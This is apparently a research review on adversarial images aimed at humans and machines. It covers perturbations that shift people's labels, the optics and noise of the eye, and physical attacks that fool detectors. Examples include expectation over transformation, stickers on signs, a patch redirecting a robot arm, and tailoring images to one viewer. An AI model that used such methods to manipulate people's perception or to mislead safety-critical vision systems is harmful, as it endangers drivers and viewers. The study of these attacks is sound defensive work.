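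The test as described has no threshold for how many "crocodile" answers would count as a refutation. With enough participants, a rise from 1% to 2% would be statistically reliable, even though 98% of the answers would still be correct. A refutation should require that most viewers say "crocodile".

### Is the viewer wrong, or the label?

A photograph changed by 1% per pixel value still shows what it showed before, but at 7.7% that is doubtful. If an altered photograph of a dog now contains a clear frog, a person who answers "frog" may be right.

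When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs, 70% of answers named the target, although for some targets the images often looked unconvincing. Noise has no correct label for viewers to get wrong. The procedure added enough of an animal for people to recognise it, which is closer to drawing than to deceiving. The same procedure, with the same limit on how much it could change an image, altered the photographs, so it probably drew the target into those too.

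*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) looked for such drawings in the perturbations themselves. A perturbation from a single ordinary network usually looks like noise, but the researchers suspected that it contains fragments of recognisable objects. They thought averaging perturbations from many networks would bring these out, because the noise differs from network to network. For each of 200 photographs, they computed perturbations on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. They then increased the contrast of the averages and showed them to people who did not see the photographs. Participants picked the photograph's original category from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

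Menn and colleagues distinguish two ways in which perturbations work. Untargeted attacks mostly mask the object by adding a negative of its features to the photograph, which lowers their contrast. Targeted attacks more often add features of the wrong category. In both cases, the recognisable parts of the perturbation cause much of the loss in accuracy. Four test networks labelled 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly. When they applied only the part of the averaged perturbation within the object's outline, with changes of 2% per value, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%. Applying only the part outside the outline reduced it to between 61% and 69%.

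These participants saw the perturbations amplified and without the photographs, so the experiment does not show that a 2% change alters what people see in a photograph. It does help explain the wormholes. If attacks tend to erase the old object and sketch a new one, then a good guide model and a large enough perturbation budget will make the sketch visible to people too.

Which label is right also matters when testing machines. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and three colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained a network that set a record on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as horse, ship and truck. Under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255 (3.1%) of its range, it still labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. The team then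 checked whether people could recognise the 2,629 pictures the network had mislabelled.

Three members of the team labelled the attacked pictures and then the originals. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions, and at least 21% lower for each person. Assuming people would label all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, which implies about 64% on the 2,629 difficult pictures. The team had separately predicted that networks would level off near 90% on this test, based on how accuracy rises with computing power and data. They take the match as a sign that about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their labels.

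Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the pictures as "invalid". A picture counted as valid if at least two of four raters (three people and the AI model GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Most of the invalid pictures showed no clear object. The other 39%, roughly 280 pictures, were "deceptive", meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. These are the closest match to the wormholes, and they came from a routine test of a network, with no attempt to influence people.

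The evidence is limited. All three raters belonged to the research team, and some of the pictures were so small that they were hard to recognise before the attack. All the pictures had also already fooled one of the best-defended networks, so the raters' error rate is a poor guide to how often people would misidentify an average attacked photograph. Still, the raters could take their time, and they could be highly confident in a wrong answer.

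Bartoldson and colleagues treat the same pictures both as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception", which means that the viewers are wrong, and as invalid data to remove from the test because the labels are wrong. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Removing the pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

Whether viewers of an altered image are wrong depends on what the label is supposed to record. If it records what stood in front of the camera, an altered photograph of a horse is still a photograph of a horse, and a viewer who says "dog" is mistaken. This sense matters when someone uses a photograph as evidence. If the label records what the picture depicts, the viewer who says "dog" is correct, just like someone who recognises a dog in a painting. On that reading, if every attentive viewer sees a dog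 in the altered picture, they are not wrong about it, however small the change. For many of these images, viewers are also correct if the standard is what they would conclude with more time, because longer viewing, at least up to 800 milliseconds, did not make people see the original animal again in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues.

The second reading fits the wormholes better. Their perturbations seem to add real features of the target, and work on teaching supports this. *Robustified* guides can also make a picture look more like the category it already belongs to. *L-WISE* (2024) used this to train beginners in unfamiliar image categories. The method began with easy, strongly enhanced pictures, then moved to harder ones while fading out the enhancement. Learners became more accurate on unaltered test pictures and finished training sooner. Enhancement that added only quirks of the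 network would have been more likely to mislead them once it was gone. But the method also chose which pictures to show, so the enhancement may explain only part of the improvement.

It is still surprising that one can redraw a dog as a frog while moving the image less than a quarter of the usual distance between two photographs. The result is strong evidence that human categories lie close together, but much weaker evidence that people misperceive what is in front of them.

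### Do the same images work on everyone?

Gaziv and colleagues pooled their participants' answers, and some images had answers from only two people. The 60% average could mean that some images worked on nearly everyone and others on nobody, or that each image worked on only some viewers. They list as an open question which wormholes all people share and which are specific to one person.

People mostly agree with each other about strange images. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, where each picture was built to make two robustified networks disagree, two participants gave the same answer 81.3% of the time on average. Seventeen other robustified networks agreed with individual participants only 67.3% of the time. This limits what we can infer about the guide networks from the wormholes. A network can share enough features with people to push them towards a target and still have different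 boundaries between categories.

But people who agree on these pictures may still have individual weaknesses. Each of the four main networks that Reznik and colleagues tested did no better than chance on pictures built against it, but matched people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures built against the others. Direct attacks exposed flaws that attacks on similar systems missed, and no one had built the pictures against a particular participant. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2015 suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial vulnerabilities, which stay hidden because it is so hard to target one person in an experiment.

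*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) describes a first attempt at such targeting. Wei, Zhang and colleagues generated about 20,000 handwritten digits near the boundaries between a network's categories, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7. To keep the digits natural-looking, they used a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people. People clearly disagreed about more than half of the digits.

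The researchers then adjusted networks to predict participants' answers. Training on the group's answers raised accuracy on the ambiguous digits by about 20%, and further training on one person's answers added about 5%. The personalized network predicted better than the group network for 241 of the 246 participants. Its advantage was largest for the most ambiguous digits, so people differ consistently in how they interpret an unclear picture.

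In the last experiment, 18 people each labelled 500 digits in a laboratory. Wei and colleagues adjusted a network to each person and generated new digits for pairs of participants, designed so that one would see, say, a 3 and the other a 7. The share of digits on which the pair split between the two intended answers rose by about 3% from the first round. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer meant for them rose by about 12%. Both increases were statistically reliable.

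This shows that a model of a particular person can give an attacker some extra control over that person's answers. Wei and colleagues needed 500 answers from each participant to gain this modest advantage. The digits aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they had no clear correct answer to begin with. A related project, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* (2025), collected 22,450 answers from 66 people about faces with uncertain expressions, and proposes that people also differ in where one emotion ends and another begins. Neither project took a picture that someone recognised easily and found a small change that would fool that person but not others.

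## What happens to a crafted image between the screen and the brain?

An image classifier receives the exact pixel values an attacker chose, but a person receives light from a screen of unknown brightness. That light crosses a room and passes through the pupil and lens before landing on the moving retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. An attacker who tailors an image to one person therefore chooses the pixel values but not the signal that reaches that person's nerves. The claim that this makes people hard to attack is called the analog argument.

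### The argument in its strongest form

The argument appeared in online discussions soon after research on adversarial examples began. In a 2015 forum comment on fooling images, one commenter compared making them to keeping a copy of someone's mind in a simulation. The attacker flashes an image, sees which button the person presses, then rewinds time and tries a slightly different image. The commenter thought this probably works only if the mind responds identically each time, and that analog noise protects biological minds by making their responses partly random. Other commenters noted, also without measurements, that people can look at things in different light or from another angle.

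The argument is easier to assess in symbols. With i again for the original photograph and δ for the perturbation, the signal in a viewer's retina at time t is

s(t) = Tₜ(i + δ) + ηₜ,

where Tₜ stands for everything that the screen, the room, the eye's optics and the eye's movements do to the picture at that moment, and ηₜ is noise. For a classifier, T leaves the picture alone and η is zero. If T blurs and shifts the tiny changes that make up δ, and η is larger than they are, they may no longer add up as they do in a network. The attacker also can't know T or η in advance, and both will be different a tenth of a second later.

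The eye could protect against a perturbation by blurring it away or by changing it unpredictably. Unpredictable changes are the stronger defence because they are harder for an attacker to plan for. Blur stays much the same from one moment to the next, so an attacker can measure it and put the perturbation into whatever detail survives, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their simulated retina in 2018.

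### From pixel values to light

Suppose a photograph 224 pixels wide spans 6 degrees of a person's view, which makes it about 6.3 cm wide on a screen 60 cm away. There are 60 arcminutes in a degree, so each pixel is

6 × 60 / 224 ≈ 1.6 arcminutes wide.

If the viewer moves back to 1.2 metres from the screen, each pixel's apparent size shrinks to 0.8 arcminutes. The picture looks about 30% narrower from 45 degrees to one side. An attacker targeting a distant stranger doesn't know the viewing distance or angle.

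The screen also changes the size of the perturbation, because the light from a standard screen is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power of 2.2. Elsayed (2021), in the talk *Adversarial examples for humans*, describes a change of 2 levels as less than 1% of the range, which is true of the pixel values. But raising a mid-grey pixel from 128 to 130 produces about 3.5% more light, and raising a dark pixel from 30 to 32 produces about 15% more.

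Room light reduces these differences. If reflections add light equal to 5% of the screen's white, the 3.5% difference falls to 2.8%, and the 15% difference in the dark area falls to 2.3%. Light from a sunny window can therefore wash out most of a perturbation in the shadows of a photograph while weakening it much less elsewhere.

### Is a change of two levels visible?

Light scatters inside the eye, the cornea and lens focus it imperfectly, and diffraction at the pupil spreads it further. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured the finest detail people can see despite this blur. They slid a display towards and away from 18 observers to vary the fineness of a pattern without resampling it. For black-and-white patterns at the centre of gaze, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree. The example photograph has only 37 pixels per degree, so the blur does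 not hide its pixels. The viewer would have to move back to about 1.5 metres for the finest pattern its pixels can form to disappear.

At 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, Ashraf and colleagues found a limit 2.3 times lower than at the centre. They model the limit as proportional to 1/(1 + k·e), where e is the angle from the centre and k is a constant. By interpolation, that formula gives about 68 pixels per degree at 3 degrees, the edge of the example photograph when the viewer looks at its middle. The limits for colour are lower. For yellow-violet patterns, the limit is 53 pixels per degree at the centre and, by the same interpolation, about 25 at the edge, which is too low to resolve the photograph's pixels. A network receives the blue channel at the same resolution as the others, so an attack designed only for networks may use part of its budget on detail that no viewer can see.

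Those limits apply to strong contrast, but a perturbation is faint. Lukyanova, Ameln and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-cone visual acuity can be achieved with less than 1 arcmin retinal slip*, take 1% as the smallest contrast that people can detect. Two levels at mid-grey produce a contrast of 3.5%, which is above that threshold, but the 1% figure holds only for patterns whose size makes them easy to see.

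A rough calculation shows how much the size matters. In the model that Ashraf and colleagues fitted, sensitivity to contrast falls by a constant factor for each additional cycle per degree, where a cycle is one light stripe plus one dark one. Their limit of 94 pixels per degree is 47 cycles per degree. If the faintest visible contrast is 1% for very coarse stripes and 100% at that limit, then at f cycles per degree it is

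0.01 × 100^(f/47).

In the example photograph, stripes one pixel wide have 18.7 cycles per degree and would need a contrast of about 6% to be seen. Stripes four pixels wide would need about 1.6%. A perturbation of plus and minus two levels on a mid-grey background would therefore be visible with four-pixel stripes but not with one-pixel stripes.

This is only an estimate, because visibility also depends on how a pattern changes over time, which the contrast model *castleCSF* (2024) includes, and because the texture of a photograph hides faint patterns that would show on plain grey. Still, the estimate agrees with the weak but reliable bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found with changes of two levels. Gaziv and colleagues used changes of about 20 levels on average, or more than 30% in contrast at mid-grey, which the eye's optics would not remove.

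### Photon noise and the spacing of cones

Cones, the cells that handle daylight and colour vision, are most crowded near the centre of gaze. In *Human foveal cone photoreceptor topography and its dependence on eye length*, Wang, Bensaid and colleagues (2019) counted roughly 12,000 to 19,000 cones per square degree there in 28 living eyes. At that density, one pixel of the example photograph covers 9 to 14 cones. Lukyanova and colleagues found that rows of cones were 25 to 31 arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute) apart in seven people, so a pixel spans three or four rows.

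The cones at the centre of the retina are therefore packed more closely than the picture's pixels. Optical blur causes much of the usual limit on sharpness there. *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* reports that 16 people could resolve details of 20.6 to 28.5 arcseconds with their optical blur corrected. The limit of 94 pixels per degree corresponds to 38 arcseconds.

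The first source of noise is light itself. Photons arrive at random, so even under steady light a cone absorbs a different number from one moment to the next. *Computational-observer analysis of illumination discrimination* (Ding, Radonjić and colleagues, 2019) models this as Poisson variability, in which the typical fluctuation is the square root of the average. A cone that absorbs 1,000 photons on average fluctuates by about 32, or 3.2%, which is nearly as much as the two-level perturbation changes the light. Ten such cones under one pixel absorb 10,000 photons together on average, and that total fluctuates by only 1%.

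Pooling over many pixels also helps the attacker. If the brain combines the signals as the attacker expects, the perturbation's effects add up while the noise mostly cancels, as in a network. Noise makes a viewer's answers less consistent, but it doesn't remove a steady bias in one direction.

*A computational observer model of spatial contrast sensitivity* (Cottaris, Wandell and colleagues, 2020) reports that a simulated observer reading the light absorbed by the cones of a stationary retina is 5 to 10 times more sensitive to contrast than people are. So photon noise doesn't seem to be what limits human sensitivity either, and people lose a great deal of faint detail for other reasons, such as later processing or eye movements. That loss gives them some protection, since an attacker needs a stronger perturbation to overcome it. It differs from the noise described in the 2015 comment, though,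 because the loss is the same every time.

Researchers also understand the early stages well enough to simulate them. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* describes a method that rebuilds images from simulated noisy cone signals to measure what the eye's optics and the spacing of its cones have removed. An attacker could use such a simulation to check whether a perturbation is likely to survive these stages.

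### Eyes that never hold still

Even when people stare at one point, their eyes make small movements. In slow drift, gaze wanders along an irregular path. Microsaccades are quick jumps that interrupt the drift, and tremor is a fast jitter that *The effects of fixational tremor on the retinal image* puts at roughly the size of one central cone. Niehorster, Tamborski and colleagues (2025), in *The best fixation target revisited*, measured drifts and microsaccades in six people with an instrument that tracks the retina directly. Their averages can be converted into pixels of the example photograph:

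| Structure or movement | Visual angle | Pixels of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing between rows of central cones | 25–31 arcseconds | 0.3 |
| Tremor | about one central cone | about 0.3 |
| Net drift between two microsaccades | about 6.6 arcminutes | 4 |
| One microsaccade (1.6 to 2 per second) | 14–16 arcminutes | 9–10 |

Estimates of drift speed vary widely. Lukyanova and colleagues report an average of about 13 arcminutes per second, or 8 pixels per second in the example. Rucci, Ahissar and colleagues (2025), in *The visual system does not operate like a camera*, give 40 to 50 arcminutes per second for demanding tasks with the head held still, and more than a degree per second with the head free. They explain that the figure depends on the task, the instrument and how researchers filter the recording. At any of these speeds, a perturbation that depends on fine detail will not stay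 on the same cones for long.

These eye movements shift the photograph and its perturbation together. If a panda slides four pixels to the left across the retina, the perturbation slides with it and stays lined up with the panda's ears, unlike the upside-down perturbations of 2018, which no longer lined up with the picture. Eye movements seem to be the best support for the analog argument, but they protect people only if the brain's response to fine detail changes with where that detail falls on the retina.

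The eye's response to the very finest detail varies across the retina. *It's not easy seeing green* recounts that a tiny, dim spot of light appears to change colour as it lands in different places, because the three types of cone are scattered and respond differently. Near the centre of gaze, each pixel of the example photograph covers about ten cones, which averages out much of this variation. Four degrees away, the cones are 1.5 to 1.8 arcminutes apart, and a pixel covers only about one. A perturbation that relied on the exact colour of single pixels would be unreliable there.

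Eye movement helps people see slightly larger details. Lukyanova and colleagues asked participants which way a tiny letter E pointed. When the letter appeared for 3 milliseconds, too briefly for any real movement, the smallest strokes people could make out were 1.07 times the spacing between rows of cones. After 600 milliseconds of natural drift, the figure was 0.75. *Neuronal control of fixation and fixational eye movements* reviews experiments in which researchers cancelled the drift by moving the picture with the eye. This made fine stripes harder to see but had little effect on coarse ones. *Bayesian Dynamical Modeling of Fixational Eye Movements* likewise concludes that the visual system copes well with the blur that this constant motion might cause.

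Rucci and colleagues go further, arguing that the brain encodes space through the changes in light that eye movements produce, and that natural viewing never gives it "a frozen input". They were replying to the vision researcher Gur, who holds that people see through snapshots taken whenever the eye lands somewhere new. If Rucci and colleagues are right, the same perturbation produces a different sequence of signals on every drift path, and no attacker can choose the sequence. Yet people recognise the same letter whichever sequence it produces. If they pick up a faint cat-like outline equally well, the movement doesn't protect them. The experiments on drift used letters and stripes, so they don't settle whether drift protects people from crafted images.

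Adaptation is a further problem for an attacker who wants to fix the signal exactly. The retina responds mainly to change, so an image held still on the same cells would fade within seconds, along with the perturbation.

Blinks matter less, because the same perturbation is still on the screen when the eyes open again. According to *The perceptual consequences and neurophysiology of eye blinks*, people blink about every four seconds, and each blink cuts the light roughly a hundredfold for 40 to 200 milliseconds, which blacks out perhaps 2.5% of viewing time. Microsaccades are also interruptions, but they affect more of the viewing time. *Peripheral targets attenuate miniature eye movements during fixation* notes that people are less sensitive to brightness for around 100 milliseconds near each one, which at 1.6 to 2 per second is 16% to 20% of the time.

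Experiments on people already show that an attacker does not need exact control of the signal. Participants in the study by Gaziv and colleagues and in the later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues worked online, so the researchers had little control over room light, distance or angle, and the participants' eyes moved normally. The images still changed their answers. The analog argument could still hold for perturbations that are weaker or depend on finer detail.

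### What exact control takes

One experiment came close to controlling the signal in each cone. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes Oz, a system that aims a laser at single cones in a living eye. The researchers wanted to show people a colour that no natural light can produce. The three types of cone, called L, M and S, respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so any natural light that excites M cones also excites at least one of the others. Stimulating only the M cones would send the brain a signal it never normally receives.

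The researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each of five people and classified them by type. During the experiment, the participant bit on a bar to keep their head still, and eye drops widened the pupil and paralysed the eye's focusing. A deformable mirror corrected the eye's blur. An infrared beam imaged the retina, and software used each strip of the image to work out where the eye had moved, which took about 0.8 milliseconds. The system then delivered 100,000 tiny doses of laser light per second to the chosen cones. This produced a coloured square 0.9 degrees wide, 4 degrees to the side of where the person was looking.

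Participants described the colour, which the researchers named "olo", as a blue-green of unprecedented saturation. They had to add white light to it before it matched the purest natural colour of similar hue, which shows that it lay outside the normal range. When Fong and colleagues shifted each dose by about two cones as a control, the colour reverted towards the ordinary colour of the laser. People could also tell the orientation of a red line on an olo background when the doses were accurate, but could only guess when the doses were shifted.

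Three of the five participants were co-authors, although they did not know which condition they were seeing. The best fit to the data suggests that only a third of the light the cones captured went to the intended cells. That was still enough to produce a new colour, so an attack that works through single cones could tolerate a lot of stray light, but not a position error of two cones.

Scaling this up would be hard. A version covering 2 × 2 degrees, with the person free to look around, would need about 40,000 mapped cones and ten million doses per second. Fong and colleagues say they would have to map a patch of retina twice as wide as the free-gaze field, so the example photograph would require a patch 12 degrees across. Nobody could do this to a person without their knowledge. Oz also changed the colours people saw, which is a different effect from making them mistake one object for another.

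### What an eye-tracked headset could fix

A headset is a more realistic way to reduce the difference between the image's pixels and the light that reaches the eye. A closed headset holds the screen at a known distance and angle and shuts out room light, while a see-through headset fixes the distance but lets room light in. Resolution is not a major obstacle. *Statically foveated freeform OST-HMD system with wide FOV and high perceived resolution* describes optics for a see-through headset that shows about 60 pixels per degree in the central region, where people look most, which is enough to show every pixel of the example photograph.

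With eye tracking, an attacker would know roughly where the person is looking and could keep the fine parts of a perturbation where vision is sharpest. Many headsets already track gaze so they can lower the resolution away from its centre, which saves computing power. *Real-Time Eyeblink Detector and Eye State Classifier for Virtual Reality (VR) Headsets* shows that software can also detect blinks inside a headset as they happen, so an attacker could wait for the eyes to reopen or swap one picture for another while they are closed.

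Such a headset could not aim at single cones. Niehorster and colleagues put the precision of even the best video-based eye trackers at about 2.4 arcminutes, and changes in pupil size can make these trackers register movements that never happened. The cones that Oz targeted were about 1.6 arcminutes apart, so the two-cone shift that ruined its colours was only about 3.2 arcminutes. The retinal tracker that Niehorster and colleagues used was about 15 times more precise than the video trackers, but it needs a chin rest and a laboratory. An ordinary headset also does not correct the blur of the wearer's own eye.

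An error of 2.4 arcminutes is one and a half pixels in the example photograph. That is too large for a perturbation that must land on particular cells, but small compared with an outline several pixels wide, such as the edge-like patterns that people seemed to respond to in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues. A perturbation made of such patterns might not need the eye tracker.

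## Do changes of angle, lighting and noise defeat crafted images?

The analog argument closely resembles an earlier one about machine vision. A camera on a moving car never receives the same pixels twice, because its distance, angle and lighting keep changing. In 2017, one group of researchers concluded that this variation makes adversarial examples almost harmless to cars. Another group replied the same year with an object that fooled a classifier from most viewpoints.

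### A stop sign and a turtle

Earlier work had found that an altered photograph can still fool a classifier after being printed and rephotographed, at least from close up and straight on. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when the camera moves. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a program that finds and names the objects in a scene, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

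The attack that survived best at half a metre lost most of its effect at 1.5 metres. Of the pictures that fooled YOLO as digital files, 32% no longer fooled it when photographed from half a metre, and 86% no longer did from 1.5 metres. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the perturbation made almost no difference.

Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. In one run it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. A car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over many frames.

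Greater distance did not always make the perturbations fail more often, however. When the researchers used one attack to build perturbations on a separate traffic-sign classifier, 70% failed at half a metre but only 22% at 1.5 metres. These perturbations had coarser patterns, which a camera can pick up from further away. The researchers hardly tested angle, and they computed every perturbation for a single view. They ended by asking whether anyone could build examples that work in most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

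In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made objects that fooled a classifier from many angles. They 3D-printed a turtle with a computed colour pattern and took 100 photographs while walking around it and moving it up and down. A standard classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16, and recognised a turtle in only 2. It reliably recognised an unaltered copy. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less effective. The classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 31, and recognised a baseball in 10. The researchers had picked both target labels at random.

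By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had written the stop-sign paper with a fourth researcher, had changed their view. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical objects that fooled YOLO and a second widely used detector, although the objects needed large perturbations.

### Averaging over many views

The turtle was made using expectation over transformation. An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the target class for one exact set of pixels. This method raises the average probability across many versions of the picture, as a camera might capture them.

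Let i be the original image and δ the perturbation, as before, and let T be what one viewing condition does to a picture, such as turning it by 10 degrees and darkening it slightly. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

E[ log P(c | T(i + δ)) ] − λ · E[ d(T(i + δ), T(i)) ].

E is the average over viewing conditions drawn at random from a range the attacker chooses. P(c | T(i + δ)) is the probability the network assigns to the target class c for the altered picture under condition T. The logarithm is very negative when that probability is close to zero, so a perturbation that fails badly from some angles scores poorly. In the second term, d measures how different the altered and original pictures look under the same condition. Athalye and colleagues used a colour scale on which equal distances correspond roughly to equal visible differences. The number λ sets how heavily visible changes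 count against the attack.

Suppose one perturbation raises the log-probability of "rifle" by 4 from the front but lowers it by 3 from each of three other angles, for an average change of (4 − 9)/4 = −1.25. A second perturbation raises it by 1 from each of the four angles, for an average of +1. An attack computed for the front view would select the first perturbation, while expectation over transformation selects the second.

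The calculation is simple because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of viewing conditions, computes the gradient for each, and moves δ along the average of these gradients. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views, with at least 8 new views at each step.

The printed objects were designed for a wide range of conditions, including every rotation, lighting from half to double the normal level, errors in the printed colours, and random noise with a typical size of up to 0.1 per pixel value, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. This range only roughly approximated real printing, lighting and cameras, but the objects still worked. An attacker therefore needs only a plausible range of angles and lighting, rather than the advance knowledge of exact conditions that the analog argument assumes is necessary.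 The method isn't guaranteed to work outside that range.

No perturbation can survive every transformation. One that replaced each pixel with a random value, for example, would erase the image of the turtle along with the perturbation.

### Physical attacks since then

Researchers still commonly use expectation over transformation to build physical attacks, according to *AdvScene* (2026). The gap between a digital file and the real world is as large as proponents of the analog argument suppose. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared digital patches with printed copies and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed on average. Even in a laboratory with constant lighting, most pixels changed between photographs of the same scene taken 30 seconds apart.

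Many attacks still work when these conditions change, but less well. For *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers photographed 30 types of printed patch 540 times under different lighting, distances and angles. As the camera moved back to 9 metres, the patches became less effective, and a score for the detector's accuracy rose from 60% to 85%. The best digital attack is not always the best physical one. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), patches placed off the vehicles worked best in digital tests, but patches on the vehicles generally worked better in real photographs.

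Commercial systems have resisted better. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading brands against published attacks that use stickers to hide a stop sign or speed-limit sign from the car. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, at least one attack worked every time on one function of one car.

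Both figures are for attacks built on one system and tried on another, so the need for transfer cannot by itself explain the drop. The original papers had mostly tested transfer between research models, whereas these attacks targeted commercial products. Wang and colleagues suggest that one major factor is the cars' memory. Once a car had detected a sign, it kept that detection in memory until it had driven past. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

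Such a memory can have a very large effect. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign, and a sticker hides the sign 90% of the time. If the chances were independent, the sticker would hide the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A fake sign that worked 10% of the time would register at least once in 65% of approaches. Real chances are not independent, since a pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next, but the sticker must still work every time, while the fake sign has to work only once. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) makes a similar point about security cameras, that hiding a person in one frame achieves little if the system recovers that person's identity from later frames.

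A person who looks at a picture for several seconds also gets many slightly different views of it. If one clear view is enough to recognize a dog, an attack has to work in nearly all the views. The animal pictures made with robustified networks suggest that extra views give limited protection, since the pictures worked about as well after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 100. But 800 milliseconds allows for only one or two microsaccades, and people often look for much longer.

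Recent attacks have moved to systems that act on what they see. In 8 of 15 trials in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a printed patch on a wall made a robot arm pick up a watch instead of the toy bee named in its instructions. The attackers had allowed for changes in perspective and colour when computing the patch. For *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), researchers covered a full-size Audi in printed camouflage and report that the attack also worked on real photographs from several cameras. Lighting can also serve as the attack. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes shining triangles of light onto real scenes to mislead models that interpret pictures.

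### Why randomness made a poor defence

Natural variation doesn't reliably stop attacks, but several research groups tried to stop them by adding randomness on purpose. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Two of the seven depended mainly on randomness and a third did so in part, while some used calculations that cannot be differentiated.

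One of the random defences resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger blank frame, giving about 12,500 possible versions of each picture. When its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of versions, the network still labelled 32.8% of the pictures correctly. They thought attacking many more versions would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new versions at each step of the attack and averaged the gradients. With an L∞ budget of 0.031, they reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

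Another defence randomly switched off units inside the network, which is closer to noise in the brain than noise in the eye. A single gradient was misleading because it reflected one random choice of units. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced accuracy to zero under the same limit on changes to the image.

Both defences failed for a reason that also applies to eyes. A useful system must recognise ordinary pictures whatever the random draw, so some information about the picture has to get through every time. Just as the designer of a stop sign doesn't have to predict the weather, an attacker doesn't have to predict any particular draw, because the perturbation can be put into the same kind of information.

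The comparison is seriously limited because nobody has the weights of a human brain. Athalye and colleagues knew each network's weights and the range of its randomness, and lacked only the individual random draws. The 2015 forum comment combined two obstacles, that minds respond partly at random and that nobody can rewind a person to try again. The broken defences weaken the case for the first obstacle but have little bearing on the second.

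### What noise does guarantee

Noise still gives some protection, and for one kind of noise there is an exact guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used a procedure called randomised smoothing, which can be applied to any classifier. They made many noisy copies of an image by adding random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. They ran the classifier on each copy and took its most common answer as the final one.

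For two classes, suppose the classifier gives the correct answer with probability at least p when noise is present. Then no perturbation can change the majority answer if its L2 norm is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%,

R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

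The largest perturbation that the noise is certain to defeat, 0.58, is very small compared with the noise itself. In an image with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 norm of 0.25 × √150,528 ≈ 97, about 170 times as large. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of 0.58 would change each value by less than half a brightness step.

The guarantee is small because the noise is spread over 150,528 independent directions, while the perturbation is in one. Along that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a perturbation of size 0.58 is 2.33 standard deviations. In the worst case, where the boundary between the two classes is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation, that is just enough to reduce a 99% majority to an even split.

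The same formula gives the noise needed to guarantee protection against the perturbations that researchers have tried on people:

| Perturbation | L2 norm | σ needed if p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Two brightness steps per value, ordinary networks | up to 3.0 | 1.3 |
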